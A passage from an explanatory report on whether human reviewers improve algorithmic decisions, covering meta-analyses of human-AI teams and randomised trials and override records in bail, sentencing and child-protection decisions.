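| 0.5% | 5 | 53 | 0.2% |

The same reviewer helps greatly with the fraud flags but makes the most accurate system ten times worse. She would probably override less as the system improved, but if the error rate fell from 5% to 0.5%, she would have to become ten times less likely to overturn a correct recommendation to avoid doing harm. She would also have to keep catching errors, although the previous sections gave reasons to expect that she would check less.

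*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It reported each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two groups in standard deviations. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.23). When the person was better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54).

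Two tasks reviewed by Vaccaro and colleagues show that how well people do with an AI system depends on their own skill as well as the system's accuracy. In both tasks the AI was right 73% of the time. People sorting photographs of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than if they had always accepted its answer. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves.

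Overrides tend to be less useful when the system is more accurate, because it is more likely to outperform the reviewer. A more accurate system can still improve the final decisions. People gained more from AI, compared with working alone, when it was better than they were.

Generative AI has not changed the overall pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), by the same three researchers, covers only experiments with generative AI and draws on 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 results that allowed the comparison, they did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). The uncertainty ranges for the 2024 and 2026 figures overlap, so it isn't clear that the loss has grown.

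AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers for this newer review, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The results also vary widely between experiments. The averages give an agency reason not to assume that a reviewer must help, but it can't use them to predict what will happen in its own offices.

### Explanations, warnings and deciding first

Explanations have a poor record of helping reviewers notice when a system's reason for a recommendation is bad. They did not improve predictions in Green and Chen's experiment, and the 2024 review found that they made no significant difference. An article in The Parliament Magazine, written before the EU adopted the AI Act, reports an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations even after an explanation of the algorithm and several rounds of practice.

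The 2026 review is more favourable. Generative AI that gave explanations was associated with a larger improvement over people working alone. Vaccaro and colleagues call this analysis exploratory, because experiments with explanations may differ from the others in other ways. The result also calls for caution because an explanation can raise accuracy just by persuading people to follow a system that is usually right, without helping them notice when it is wrong.

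*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* shows how this can happen. It compared interfaces that differed in how finely they broke down the AI's advice and whether they explained it in words. With the first interface, participants followed right advice 67.8% of the time and overrode wrong advice 43.8% of the time. With the second, they followed right advice more often (77.4%) but overrode wrong advice less often (35.4%). Because three-quarters of the advice was right, total errors were lower with the second interface (about 33% of trials, compared with 38%), even though participants were no better at telling right advice from wrong. An agency that looked only at total errors would choose the second interface, which would leave people worse off when the system's advice about them was wrong.

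Green and Chen got the best results in both tasks when participants made their own prediction before they saw the score, as the EDPS recommends. This also cut the racial gap in the score's influence from 0.38 to 0.07. It seems to have worked partly as training, because the predictions these participants made before seeing the score were better than those of people who never saw one. However, this method takes reviewers more time, because they have to assess every file themselves before they see the score. Even these participants did not learn to rely less on the algorithm when it was wrong.

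Telling participants the outcome after each case, which Green and Chen also regarded as a form of training, did harm. In the pretrial task, it removed almost all the benefit of the risk score. After the first case, participants moved towards predictions of 0% and 100%, apparently because each defendant either had or hadn't got into trouble. But one defendant turning up in court doesn't make a 30% prediction wrong, because about seven in ten such defendants should turn up.

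The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study had asked for this kind of feedback, and EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their performance and possible biases. Green and Chen's result suggests reporting results in batches, but it isn't a reason to withhold them. A reviewer who is told that 160 of the 200 payments they stopped last year turned out to be honest claims can see how often they were wrong to stop a payment, which a single outcome can't show.

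Showing people where a system tends to fail looks more promising. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) told participants how accurate an AI was on particular types of case, in the bird and hotel-review tasks and a third task with satellite images. They found that these descriptions could help people identify the AI's failures and rely on it more where it was accurate. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) distinguishes such cues about a category of cases from cues about a single output, such as an explanation or an expression of confidence.

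For the invented agency, a cue about a category might be a line on the screen that reads "often wrong for people with two employers". That line would help the woman with two jobs far more than a list of the factors behind her score of 78. But the agency can write it only if somebody has already investigated enough claims from people with two employers to know that it is true.

Reviewers also need to be able to say that they don't know. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people who could consult an AI almost stopped withholding answers, even though its advice was usually wrong. They answered more questions and got fewer right. When paid for accuracy, they sought and followed the advice less and did better, but they were still far less willing to withhold an answer than people without the AI. In a benefit office, a reviewer telephones the employer when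 she recognises that she doesn't know the answer, so she may not call if a confident recommendation discourages her from admitting doubt.

It may be better to have people and AI do different parts of a task than to ask a person to second-guess a finished recommendation. The 2026 review found better results with this division, compared both with people alone and with whichever of people or AI did better alone. This too is only an association, and the 2024 review had found just three experiments that fixed the division of labour in advance. In the fraud agency, the software could find claims where the income figures don't match, and an official could investigate why instead of deciding whether to disagree with a score.

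### Caseload, expertise and local information

The best reason to override a system is having relevant information that it lacked. Most of these experiments gave participants little such information. Green and Chen's pretrial participants saw the five facts that the algorithm had used, plus the defendant's race and gender. Professionals who worked with the Joint Research Centre's fair AI saw everything the model had used, plus gender and nationality. In both cases, the only extra facts about the person were ones that participants should not have used. Such designs are good for detecting prejudice, but they can't measure how many errors an official would catch if she could read an employer's letter or talk to the claimant.

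*The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) reports a test, carried out with a large Canadian child welfare agency, of whether language models could follow the progress of cases through caseworkers' notes. The models could help to signal progress or departures from the plan, but they missed developments that took a trained social worker's judgement to recognise, which is where staff most wanted help. The study shows that there are things a caseworker could notice and a model would miss. Because it tested software and not reviewers, it does not show how often caseworkers would notice them or how many sound recommendations they would also overturn.

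Expertise could change the results in either direction. Green and Chen's participants rated their own familiarity with criminal justice at 2.8 out of 5. A judge might recognise an unusual case that they would miss, but might also trust her own experience too much and overturn more correct recommendations. The Joint Research Centre recruited experienced professionals, but asked them to predict how many sums a stranger had completed, and a career in human resources probably does little to prepare someone for that task. The 2026 review found that people recruited from online work platforms benefited less from AI than other participants did, so experiments that rely on them may underestimate how much officials would benefit.

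Caseload is even harder to reproduce in an experiment. A participant who judges 12 pairs of applicants or 40 defendants has no backlog and no manager waiting for the monthly figures. A reviewer with too many files might approve everything, catching no errors and introducing none, or override recommendations on a quick impression, which could be worse than not reviewing them. Gaube and colleagues list available time and resources among the conditions for effective oversight, but an agency has to measure with its own staff how a backlog affects error detection and wrongful overrides.

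The article in The Parliament Magazine proposed that the AI Act should require randomised trials for each high-risk use, to test whether people in that setting can follow good advice and correct bad advice. It also proposed that nobody should introduce a system in that form if reviewers could not prevent its biases. The benefit agency could run such a trial by sending a random half of its flagged claims to reviewers, leaving the other half to the system, and then thoroughly investigating a sample from each half. It would have to release the payments in the meantime so that honest claimants in the unreviewed half did not lose money because of the experiment.

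## Randomised trials in courts and child protection

Some public agencies have tested algorithms on their own cases. In the usual design, officials see a risk score in a random half of their cases and decide the rest without it. These officials have things that participants in the experiments mostly lacked, such as police statements, colleagues and a backlog, and their decisions affect real people.

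Randomised trials in courts and child protection compare officials who decide alone with officials who also see an algorithm's score. Few include a third group in which the algorithm decides alone, because the law usually requires a person to decide. The trials can therefore measure directly whether the score helps officials, but they can only indirectly measure whether officials protect people from its mistakes.

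### The missing outcome

A court learns whether a defendant it released returned to court, but not whether a detained defendant would have returned, so nobody can count a judge's wrongful detentions. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, show that random assignment solves part of the problem. Suppose a judge decides 1,000 cases with a score and 1,000 without it. With the score, she releases 620 people who behave well and 130 who don't. Without it, she releases 600 who behave well and 150 who don't. Because the cases are assigned at random, each group should contain about the same number of people who would behave well if released. She releases 20 more of these people with the score, so she must detain about 20 fewer of them. The score has therefore prevented about 20 wrongful releases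 and 20 wrongful detentions, although nobody knows whether wrongful detentions fell from 120 to 100 or from 50 to 30.

This reasoning requires that the score affect a defendant only through the judge's decision. It would fail if, for example, a defendant behaved better because he had heard in court that an algorithm had rated him as safe.

### The Public Safety Assessment in Dane County

In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) describe what they believe was the first randomised trial of an algorithmic risk score with real criminal court decisions. The trial ran in Dane County, Wisconsin, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. At a first hearing after an arrest, the judge chose between a signature bond, which requires only a signed promise to return, and cash bail, which requires the defendant to deposit money before release. Some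 defendants pay cash bail, so it does not always lead to detention.

The tool was the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which uses the defendant's age and criminal history but not race or gender. It scores the risk of missing court and the risk of a new crime, each from 1 to 6, and gives a yes-or-no flag for violent crime. A second formula turns these into a recommendation, which the judge may ignore.

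A clerk numbered the cases in the order they arrived. The judge received a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the criminal history behind them only for even-numbered cases. The judge always had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and sometimes heard from the defence about the defendant's job, family and time in the area.

The first analyses cover 1,891 people from the first year. Overall, the PSA barely changed how often the judge imposed cash bail.

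| | Cash bail without the PSA | Cash bail with the PSA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Non-white women | 21.0% (17 of 81) | 8.2% (6 of 73) |
| White women | 20.9% (24 of 115) | 20.6% (27 of 131) |
| Non-white men | 28.7% (105 of 366) | 29.9% (110 of 368) |
| White men | 24.1% (92 of 381) | 26.6% (100 of 376) |
| Everyone | 25.2% (238 of 943) | 25.6% (243 of 948) |

The large fall for non-white women represents only 11 fewer cases. Imai and colleagues found little effect on racial differences. They found suggestive evidence that the PSA made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards high-risk men, which would widen an existing gap between the sexes.

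The judge paid some attention to the PSA's recommendation. Decisions matched it in 69.9% of cases when the judge couldn't see it and 75.5% when the judge could. But Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in the judge's error rate, whether they counted missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes. This was true for both white and non-white defendants.

They also estimated how the PSA would have done alone. No case was decided that way, so they could only calculate a range, but counts from the two papers show that a range can still be informative. In 195 of the 943 cases without a printout, the judge chose a signature bond where the PSA would have recommended cash bail. Of all the defendants given signature bonds among the 943, only 36 committed a new violent crime. Judged by new violent crime, the PSA's recommendation was therefore too harsh in at least 159 of the 195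 cases, and the judge's decision too lenient in at most 36. In another 89 cases, the judge imposed cash bail and the PSA would not have recommended it. Even if the judge was wrong in all 89, following the PSA alone would have led to at least 34 more errors than the judge made.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to the PSA, whose recommendation also takes account of missed court dates and non-violent crime. For missed court dates, the judge alone was clearly better only if an unnecessary cash bail counted as at least 1.63 times as bad as a mistaken signature bond. But no weighting that Ben-Michael and colleagues tried made the PSA clearly better than the judge.

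The PSA alone would have imposed unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge, and the gap was especially large for non-white defendants. For them, the PSA would have made significantly more errors than the judge about both new crimes and new violent crimes. In this sense the judge protected them from the algorithm. But the judge did no better with the PSA than without it, so these defendants would have been about as well off if the county had never introduced it.

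Ben-Michael and colleagues ran the same test on Llama 3, a language model from 2024, using the PSA's inputs. It also would have imposed unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge. This result is weak evidence about newer models, or about a model that could read the police officer's account.

### Why nothing changed, and what the county did next

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) summarises the final results of the whole trial. Officials' decisions moved modestly towards the PSA's recommendations when it was available. For example, 45% of defendants with a score of 5 for new crime received a signature bond when the PSA was available, compared with 58% when it wasn't. But 28% of defendants in the PSA group committed a new crime, compared with 27% in the other group. Missed court dates, violent crime, days in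 jail before trial and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly either.

Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The PSA may have been bad at distinguishing risky defendants from safe ones in Dane County, where people with high and low scores missed court at surprisingly similar rates. Bail itself may also have made little difference. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail. Of 100 defendants with a score of 5, the PSA moved about 13 from a signature bond to cash bail. If cash bail deterred 5% of those 13, it would prevent less than one offence.

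The second explanation also changes the meaning of the error rates, which count cash bail as correct for anyone who would misbehave on a signature bond, even if that person would also misbehave on cash bail. An official could therefore become much more accurate by this measure without preventing any crime.

Dane County ended randomisation without waiting for the trial's results. Clark-Bernhardt's memo *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (2019) announced that the county would print the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody from 3 January 2020. The Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review* reports the disappointing findings but still describes the PSA as a tool the county uses. In February 2026 the county announced a 12-month review of its pretrial system, according to WisPolitics' *Dane County* (2026). The announcement leaves open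 whether the county will keep using the PSA. Arnold Ventures, which funded the PSA's development, also supports the programme that will advise the county.

Dane County's result fits the wider evidence. *Man and machine* (Dyevre, 2026) reviews research on AI in criminal courts and concludes that decision aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

### A risk score for child-protection teams

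A trial in a large Colorado county had more encouraging results. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) studied teams of about five social workers who meet each weekday morning to discuss new reports of abuse or neglect. The teams choose about 30% of the families for an investigator to visit.

The tool scored each child from 1 to 20 for the risk of entering foster care within two years. The risk ranged from below 0.5% at a score of 1 to 48% at a score of 20. When a child who later entered foster care is compared with one who didn't, the first has the higher score about 76% of the time. The model relied mostly on the family's past contact with child protection and used no information about the new allegation. The tool gave no recommendation, and the team looked at the score only after hearing the allegation read aloud.

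Between November 2020 and March 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 4,681 children, by household, to have their scores available or hidden. Children kept the same status if someone reported them again. Teams didn't have to look at the scores, but their notes show they looked in at least 73% of the cases where scores were available.

Grimon and Mills measured harm with statewide hospital records because the agency's own records depend partly on whom it chooses to investigate. In the table, the p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one shown if the tool had no effect.

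| Outcome, from 30 days after the first report | Average without the tool | Change with the tool | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Injury admissions per child | 0.166 | −21% | 0.068 |
| Urgent admissions per child | 0.543 | −13% | 0.112 |
| Visits involving drugs or alcohol per child | 0.079 | −44% | 0.063 |
| Index combining six kinds of harm | 0 by definition | −0.05 standard deviations | 0.046 |
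| Share of children in the worst 1% on the index | 1.5% | −60% | 0.004 |

The 21% fall in injuries is the most striking result, but it misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, which the combined index just passes. Grimon and Mills chose the index's six components in advance, but not how to combine them, and they hadn't planned the test on the worst 1%. Still, all six components moved in the right direction, and several other ways of combining them gave similar results. Neither the number of new reports nor the number of children entering foster care changed significantly, though the trial was too small to detect even a fairly large effect on foster care.

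The evidence that the tool reduced disparities is weaker. When the scores were hidden, girls and Black, Hispanic and low-income children suffered more harm than other children. With the tool, these gaps shrank by 50% to 80%, but none of the reductions was statistically significant. Earlier drafts reported that the reductions were highly significant when tested jointly, but Grimon and Mills later traced that result to an error in how they had used their statistics software.

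The tool may also have reduced unnecessary investigations of Black children. Without it, teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate a Black child with a below-median score than other children with similar scores, but the rates were similar when teams had the tool. However, the trial included only about 170 Black children, and some groups in this comparison may have had as few as 23, in which case one child could change a group's rate by more than four points.

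### Help without obedience

With or without the tool, the teams investigated children with high scores about as often as children with low ones, and the total number of investigations didn't rise. If the tool prevented injuries, it must have done so mainly by helping teams choose better among children with similar scores.

Two findings support this. Children whom the teams decided not to investigate came to slightly less harm afterwards if the score had been available. The agency did nothing for most of these children, with or without the score, which suggests that the teams had become better at recognising who was safe. Investigators, who did not normally see the scores themselves, also found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the team had seen the score, compared with 6% otherwise.

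The teams' notes suggest a possible reason. When the score was available, teams more often mentioned siblings and custody, and used words such as "new", "prior" and "immediate". Grimon and Mills think that the score saved teams from having to piece together a family's history, so they could focus more on what had changed. For example, a team that sees a score of 17 might ask whether last night's call describes the same old problem or a worse one, a distinction the model can't make. The benefits were concentrated in complicated cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty.

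Any reminder of the family's history might have worked as well as the score. When a technical problem hid scores that should have been available, children did no better than those in the control group, which is some evidence that seeing a score mattered. But Grimon and Mills can't rule out that a score of 8 would have prompted the same discussion as a score of 17. Another trial could test this by giving some teams a short summary of past reports without a score.

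They also estimated what would have happened if the agency had simply investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. Even under assumptions that favoured the algorithm, it did no better than the teams using the tool, although the difference was not statistically significant. Following the scores would also have sent investigators to more Hispanic and low-income families than the teams did.

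Colorado's tool may have succeeded where the PSA failed because its scores predicted risk better, or because an investigation can protect a child while cash bail rarely changes what a defendant does. The social workers also had information they knew the model lacked, and Vaccaro and colleagues' review suggests that people work well with AI when they have expertise of their own. None of these explanations is proven, and with a p-value of 0.046, some of the Colorado benefit could be due to chance. Grimon and Mills cite a trial of a similar tool in another child-protection agency, which found slightly shorter discussions and some change in investigation rates but had too little data to show whether children were safer.

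After the trial, the Colorado county made the scores available for every report, and other agencies have since adopted similar tools. The original tool cost about $280,000 over two years, plus $15,000 a year for maintenance.

### When only half the cases carry a score

Agencies usually want to know what will happen if officials see a score in every case, but a trial like Dane County's shows what happens when they see it in half. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) argues that the results may differ. A judge who wants to be consistent might largely ignore a score that she receives in only half her cases. Whether she follows the score in one defendant's case then depends on how many other defendants had scores. Statisticians call this interference, and the standard analysis of a trial assumes that it doesn't happen.

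In one of their models, a judge who disagrees with a recommendation follows it with probability

b + a × z,

where z is the share of her cases that carry a score, b is how responsive she would be if she hardly ever saw one, and a is how much regular exposure adds. Suppose b is 0.2, a is 0.4, and the algorithm would detain 10 percentage points more people than she would. In a trial with z = 0.5, she follows 40% of the recommendations she disagrees with, so detention rises by 4 points in the cases with a score. If the court then gives her a score in every case, she follows 60% of them and detention rises by 6 points. The trial has underestimated the effect by a third.

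The bias can also go the other way. If a judge can deal with only so many high-risk warnings, she may take each one less seriously as she sees more of them. Suppose she follows recommendations with probability 0.6 − 0.4w, where w is the share of all her cases that carry a warning, and half of all scores are warnings. In the trial, w is 0.25, so she follows 50% of recommendations and detention rises by 5 points. When every case has a score, w is 0.5, so she follows 40% and the effect falls to 4 points. Visible mistakes could similarly erode her trust, but a bail judge rarely learns how one case turned out before deciding the next.

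Imai and colleagues tested for interference in Dane County and found no significant sign of it. Raji and Liu reply that the test could not have detected this kind. It examined whether the order of the cases mattered, but the judge saw scores in about half the cases throughout. If that share determined how responsive the judge was, the judge would have settled at one level of responsiveness early on, and a test based on case order would have missed the interference.

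Raji and Liu used the Dane County data to simulate the possible effects of different shares. The estimated effect on decisions changed by up to a factor of ten for non-white women but hardly changed for white men. The simulated judges behave as the models assume, so the results show how misleading a trial could be, but they don't measure how misleading the Dane County trial was.

Raji and Liu propose varying the share of cases in which each official sees scores. A benefit agency with 30 reviewers could give ten of them scores in every case, ten in half their cases and ten in none. If reviewers who always see scores respond to them differently from those who see them half the time, the agency will know that a half-and-half trial would have misled it. This design requires many officials, and Raji and Liu describe the Dane County data as coming from a single judge, although the final report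 refers to several commissioners.

The Colorado trial had about 170 workers, but they too saw scores for only some families. The other child-protection trial randomised whole team meetings, so a team saw scores either for every family that day or for none. This makes each day more like normal use, but a family reported twice could be in both groups, which makes it harder to compare the children in each group.

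In January 2020, Dane County went from providing scores in half of cases to providing them in all cases. A timeline by the research organisation MDRC (2023) shows that the pandemic shutdown followed in March. Any later change in officials' decisions could therefore be due to the shutdown rather than to every case having a score.

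## Records of how officials follow and override algorithms

Most agencies that give their officials an algorithm never run a randomized trial, but their case records usually show what the algorithm recommended and what the official decided, and sometimes what happened to the person afterwards. These records cover far more decisions than a trial can, though they are harder to interpret because the agencies did not choose at random which cases the algorithm would score.

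### Why an override rate says nothing about quality

The override rate, the share of recommendations that officials don't follow, is the easiest figure to calculate, but it doesn't show whether overrides reduce errors. Suppose two reviewers each see 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong, and each overrides 100, a rate of 10%. The first overrides 80 wrong recommendations and 20 right ones, which reduces the number of errors from 100 to 40. The second overrides 10 wrong ones and 90 right ones, which raises it to 180, the same result he could expect from choosing files at random.

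A very low override rate is also ambiguous. The recommendations may nearly always be right, officials may be approving them without checking, or a manager may discourage overrides. A sudden change in the rate is more informative. If overrides double in the week after a software update, the agency should check the update.

The outcomes of overridden cases can also mislead as a test of officials' judgment. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city in the United States. Defendants whom the judges released against a recommendation to detain were 14.8 percentage points more likely to miss court or be rearrested than defendants whom they released as recommended. This gap doesn't show that the overrides were mistakes, because the tool had rated the defendants released against its recommendation as the riskiest.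 They might well have had a worse record even if the judges had picked the safest people among them. The fair comparison would be with the high-risk defendants whom the judges detained, but the selective labels problem rules that out.

Researchers can instead compare decisions before and after an agency adopts a tool, but other things change at the same time. The Kentucky law governing how judges use risk scores, which was about 150 pages long, also directed police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences. Fewer of those cases would have reached a bail judge, so the average defendant judges saw may also have changed.

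### Kentucky's judges changed and then drifted back

Kentucky has used some kind of algorithm in pretrial decisions since the 1970s and made it mandatory in 2011, according to the American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform*. The 2011 law also recommended that judges release people with low or moderate scores without requiring money. Law professor Megan Stevenson found that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the following months, and by more among those the tool rated as low or moderate risk, The Intercept (2020) reports. By early 2016, more than half of this increase had disappeared. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson said.

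Her paper, *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), also reports that the total number of people released rose only slightly. Dropping the requirement for money bail changes little for defendants who would have paid it and been released anyway.

The records show the drift but do not establish its cause. Judges may have learned that the tool missed things they cared about, or they may have stopped thinking about the law once it was no longer new. Kentucky also stopped using the 2011 version of its tool at the end of June 2013, so by 2016 judges were responding to a different score. A researcher who stopped counting after six months would have reported a much larger effect than the one that lasted.

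### A recommendation that protects the judge

Agencies normally introduce a prediction of how risky a defendant is together with a recommendation about what to do. The Kentucky law offers an unusual chance to separate the two. Before June 2011, the state's judges could already learn a defendant's risk level but had no official advice on how to respond to it. Albright (2025) uses this fact in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*.

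The tool was a checklist that gave each defendant between 0 and 24 points, mostly for criminal history. Up to 5 points was low risk, 6 to 13 was moderate and 14 or more was high. A court employee called the judge, described the case and could mention the risk level but not the points. The judge decided within a few minutes. After the law took effect, the employee had to mention the level, and low and moderate cases came with a recommendation of "lenient bail", which meant release without a money requirement.

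If a recommendation only conveys information, it should have changed nothing, because judges already knew the risk level. In Albright's model, however, it also reduces the blame for a mistaken release, because the judge can say she followed the legislature's advice. Lenient bail should then become more common in low- and moderate-risk cases and stay the same in high-risk ones.

Albright tested this with about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013, excluding offences for which the law had changed arrest practice. Lenient bail rose 15 percentage points more for low- and moderate-risk cases than for high-risk cases, an increase of about half from the starting rate of 31%.

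A second comparison covers only cases close to the line between 13 and 14 points. After the law, defendants just below the line received lenient bail 12.7 percentage points more often than those just above it. Part of this gap had causes other than the recommendation, since people just above the line were also labeled "high risk" and more often had a previous felony conviction. Both differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting that earlier gap leaves about 6.2 percentage points for the recommendation, an increase of roughly 40% over the 16% rate of lenient bail among defendants with 14 points.

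This estimate could still be slightly too high, because some judges may have ignored the risk level until the law made them consider it. To estimate how often this happened, Albright looked at the line between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. Judges seem to have used the level in about 80% of cases before the law. After correcting for this, Albright puts the recommendation's effect on borderline cases at 30–40%. The use of lenient bail also rose by about 15 percentage points for people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors. Judges can easily see that such people are low-risk without a tool, so new information is unlikely to explain the rise.

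There is strong evidence that the recommendation changed decisions, although the period before the law covers less than three months, and weaker evidence that it did so by reducing blame. Judges may have followed it because they felt obliged to respect the legislature's wishes, or because they had to give a reason for departing from it, even if a few words on the telephone such as "flight risk" were enough. Either motive would also have increased lenient bail. Albright supports the blame explanation with anecdotes. In New York, judges said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to, and a Milwaukee district attorney faced calls for removal after a low bail that was inconsistent with the defendant's risk assessment.

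The Kentucky figures also show how much an override rate depends on the risk cutoff for recommending lenient bail. About 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, but only 32% had received lenient bail before the law. If judges had not changed their decisions, they would have overridden the new recommendation in at least 58% of all cases. If the legislature had recommended lenient bail only for scores below 4 points, the recommendation would have roughly matched what judges were already doing, and the same decisions would have produced far fewer overrides.

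Immigration detention may be an example of the reverse change. Albright cites Hausman's (2024) study of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, which found that release rates fell by 50% after the agency removed recommendations to release people. The agency changed its predictions at the same time, so removing the recommendations may not fully explain the fall.

### When a judge wants something the score leaves out

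Virginia piloted a risk assessment for sentencing in the late 1990s and adopted it statewide in 2002 to reduce its prison population. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) examined how it affected felony sentences. According to The Washington Informer, they used tens of thousands of convictions from 2000 to 2004, roughly two years on either side of the statewide launch.

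Judges responded to the scores by giving longer sentences to people with higher scores and shorter ones to people with lower scores. But Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that this reduced reoffending, and judges appeared to use the scores less over time. In the version they published in 2024, Stevenson and Doleac reported no detectable gain in public safety or fall in incarceration.

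The 2024 version suggests that the judges departed from the recommendations in systematic ways because they had other aims, not because they failed to use a good tool. Age is the clearest example. Young people reoffend more often, so being young raises a defendant's score. But judges have long treated young offenders more leniently because they consider them less to blame. A judge who gives a 20-year-old a shorter sentence than his score suggests may agree with the prediction and still think he deserves less punishment.

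The scores still led to harsher sentences for young defendants. After Virginia adopted the tool, people under 23 became 4 percentage points more likely to go to prison or jail, and their sentences became 12% longer relative to those of older defendants. The judges' leniency seems to have reduced the score's effect without eliminating it.

Some judges may have overridden the score because they misunderstood it. *Breaking open the "black box"* (Prison Policy Initiative, 2018) cites a survey in which 29% of Virginia's judges said they were "very familiar" with the tool, while 22% were unfamiliar or only slightly familiar with it. A judge who doesn't know that the score already reflects the defendant's age can't sensibly decide how much further to adjust for it. The sentencing record doesn't show whether a judge overrode the score on principle or because of a misunderstanding.

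### Sixty-two bail judges and their overrides

Bail is a better setting than sentencing for measuring whether overrides improve accuracy, because the law in the city that Angelova and colleagues studied gives judges only one aim at bail. They must release most defendants while keeping down "misconduct" (missed court dates and new arrests). At sentencing, as Angelova and colleagues point out, judges may lawfully pursue several aims, so a tool that predicts only reoffending can't be a complete standard for judging their decisions.

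The city has given judges algorithmic scores since the mid-2000s. The study covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020, when the city stopped using the tool because the pandemic had ended in-person interviews. The tool recommended detention for about 16% of defendants. Judges overrode 54% of those recommendations and 12% of the recommendations to release, or 18% overall. Because the tool recommended release much more often, judges made at least as many harsher overrides as lenient ones.

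A judge can depart from the tool because she ranks defendants differently or because she wants to release more or fewer people than it does. Angelova and colleagues separate these two reasons by holding the number of releases fixed. If a judge releases 80 out of 100 defendants, the researchers compare the misconduct rate among those 80 with the rate that would have occurred if the tool had released the 80 with the lowest scores. If she agrees with the tool's ranking and only prefers a different release rate, the two misconduct rates will be the same. If hers is higher, her choices about whom to release have made the decisions less accurate.

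Some of the 80 people the tool would release are people the judge detained, so there is no record of whether they would have committed misconduct if released. Angelova and colleagues estimate this using the rota that assigns judges to shifts, which makes it close to random which judge a defendant gets. Some judges release nearly everyone below a given score, so the misconduct rate among the people they release is close to the rate for the whole group. The researchers plot each judge's release rate and misconduct rate for defendants below that score, then extend the pattern to a release rate of 100%. If they had instead assumed the best or the worst about every detained defendant, the share of judges who did worse than the tool could have been anything from 0% to 98%.

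On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct among people released by 2.4 percentage points. About 90% of the judges did worse than the tool would have done, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of all the judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

The good and bad judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, at similar scores and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so nobody could have told them apart by their override rates. They also had similar ages, politics and experience, although the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. Override rates may be more informative elsewhere. Angelova and colleagues cite a study of hiring by Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in which managers who overrode a test more often ended up with worse employees. An agency has to link overrides to outcomes to find out whether its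 own override rates are related to how well its officials decide.

The weaker judges differed from the stronger ones in how they used information that the tool did not. They gave too much weight to an address outside the state, which predicts little, and too little to the warnings that pretrial staff had added to about 10% of files. After hearing a case in which somebody on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they also became more likely to detain other low-risk defendants, with no detectable effect on misconduct.

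In a survey, the weaker judges said they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race when they set money bail, while the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford to pay. The better judges also attached conditions such as treatment or counselling more often.

These judges had little opportunity to learn anything that wasn't in the file. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which was held by video and usually lasted less than five minutes. They typically asked the defendant no questions, and the prosecutor was almost never there. In the Dane County trial, the judge had a police officer's sworn account and sometimes heard from the defence, and on some measures did better than the algorithm would have done alone. The comparison is loose because the tools and methods differ, but it suggests one reason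 so few judges in the mid-Atlantic city had anything useful to add.

The results are similar when Angelova and colleagues count only missed court dates, only new crimes or only violent crimes, and when they analyze defendants of each race separately. This makes it less likely that the weaker judges were just focusing on the kind of misconduct they cared about most.

A court can't simply let the best 10% of judges override the tool and require the rest to follow it, because it generally can't tell which judges beat the tool. With an average of about 600 cases per judge, the estimates show only roughly how many do. The researchers suggest teaching judges what the better ones attend to, such as a defendant's finances, though this assumes that those judges did better because of that information.

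Public pressure does not seem to improve how judges use algorithms. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) studied judges who faced competitive partisan elections. Just before an election, these judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. They returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct hardly changed. The override rate fell before the election, so anyone watching only that rate might have thought the judges were using the tool better.

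### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

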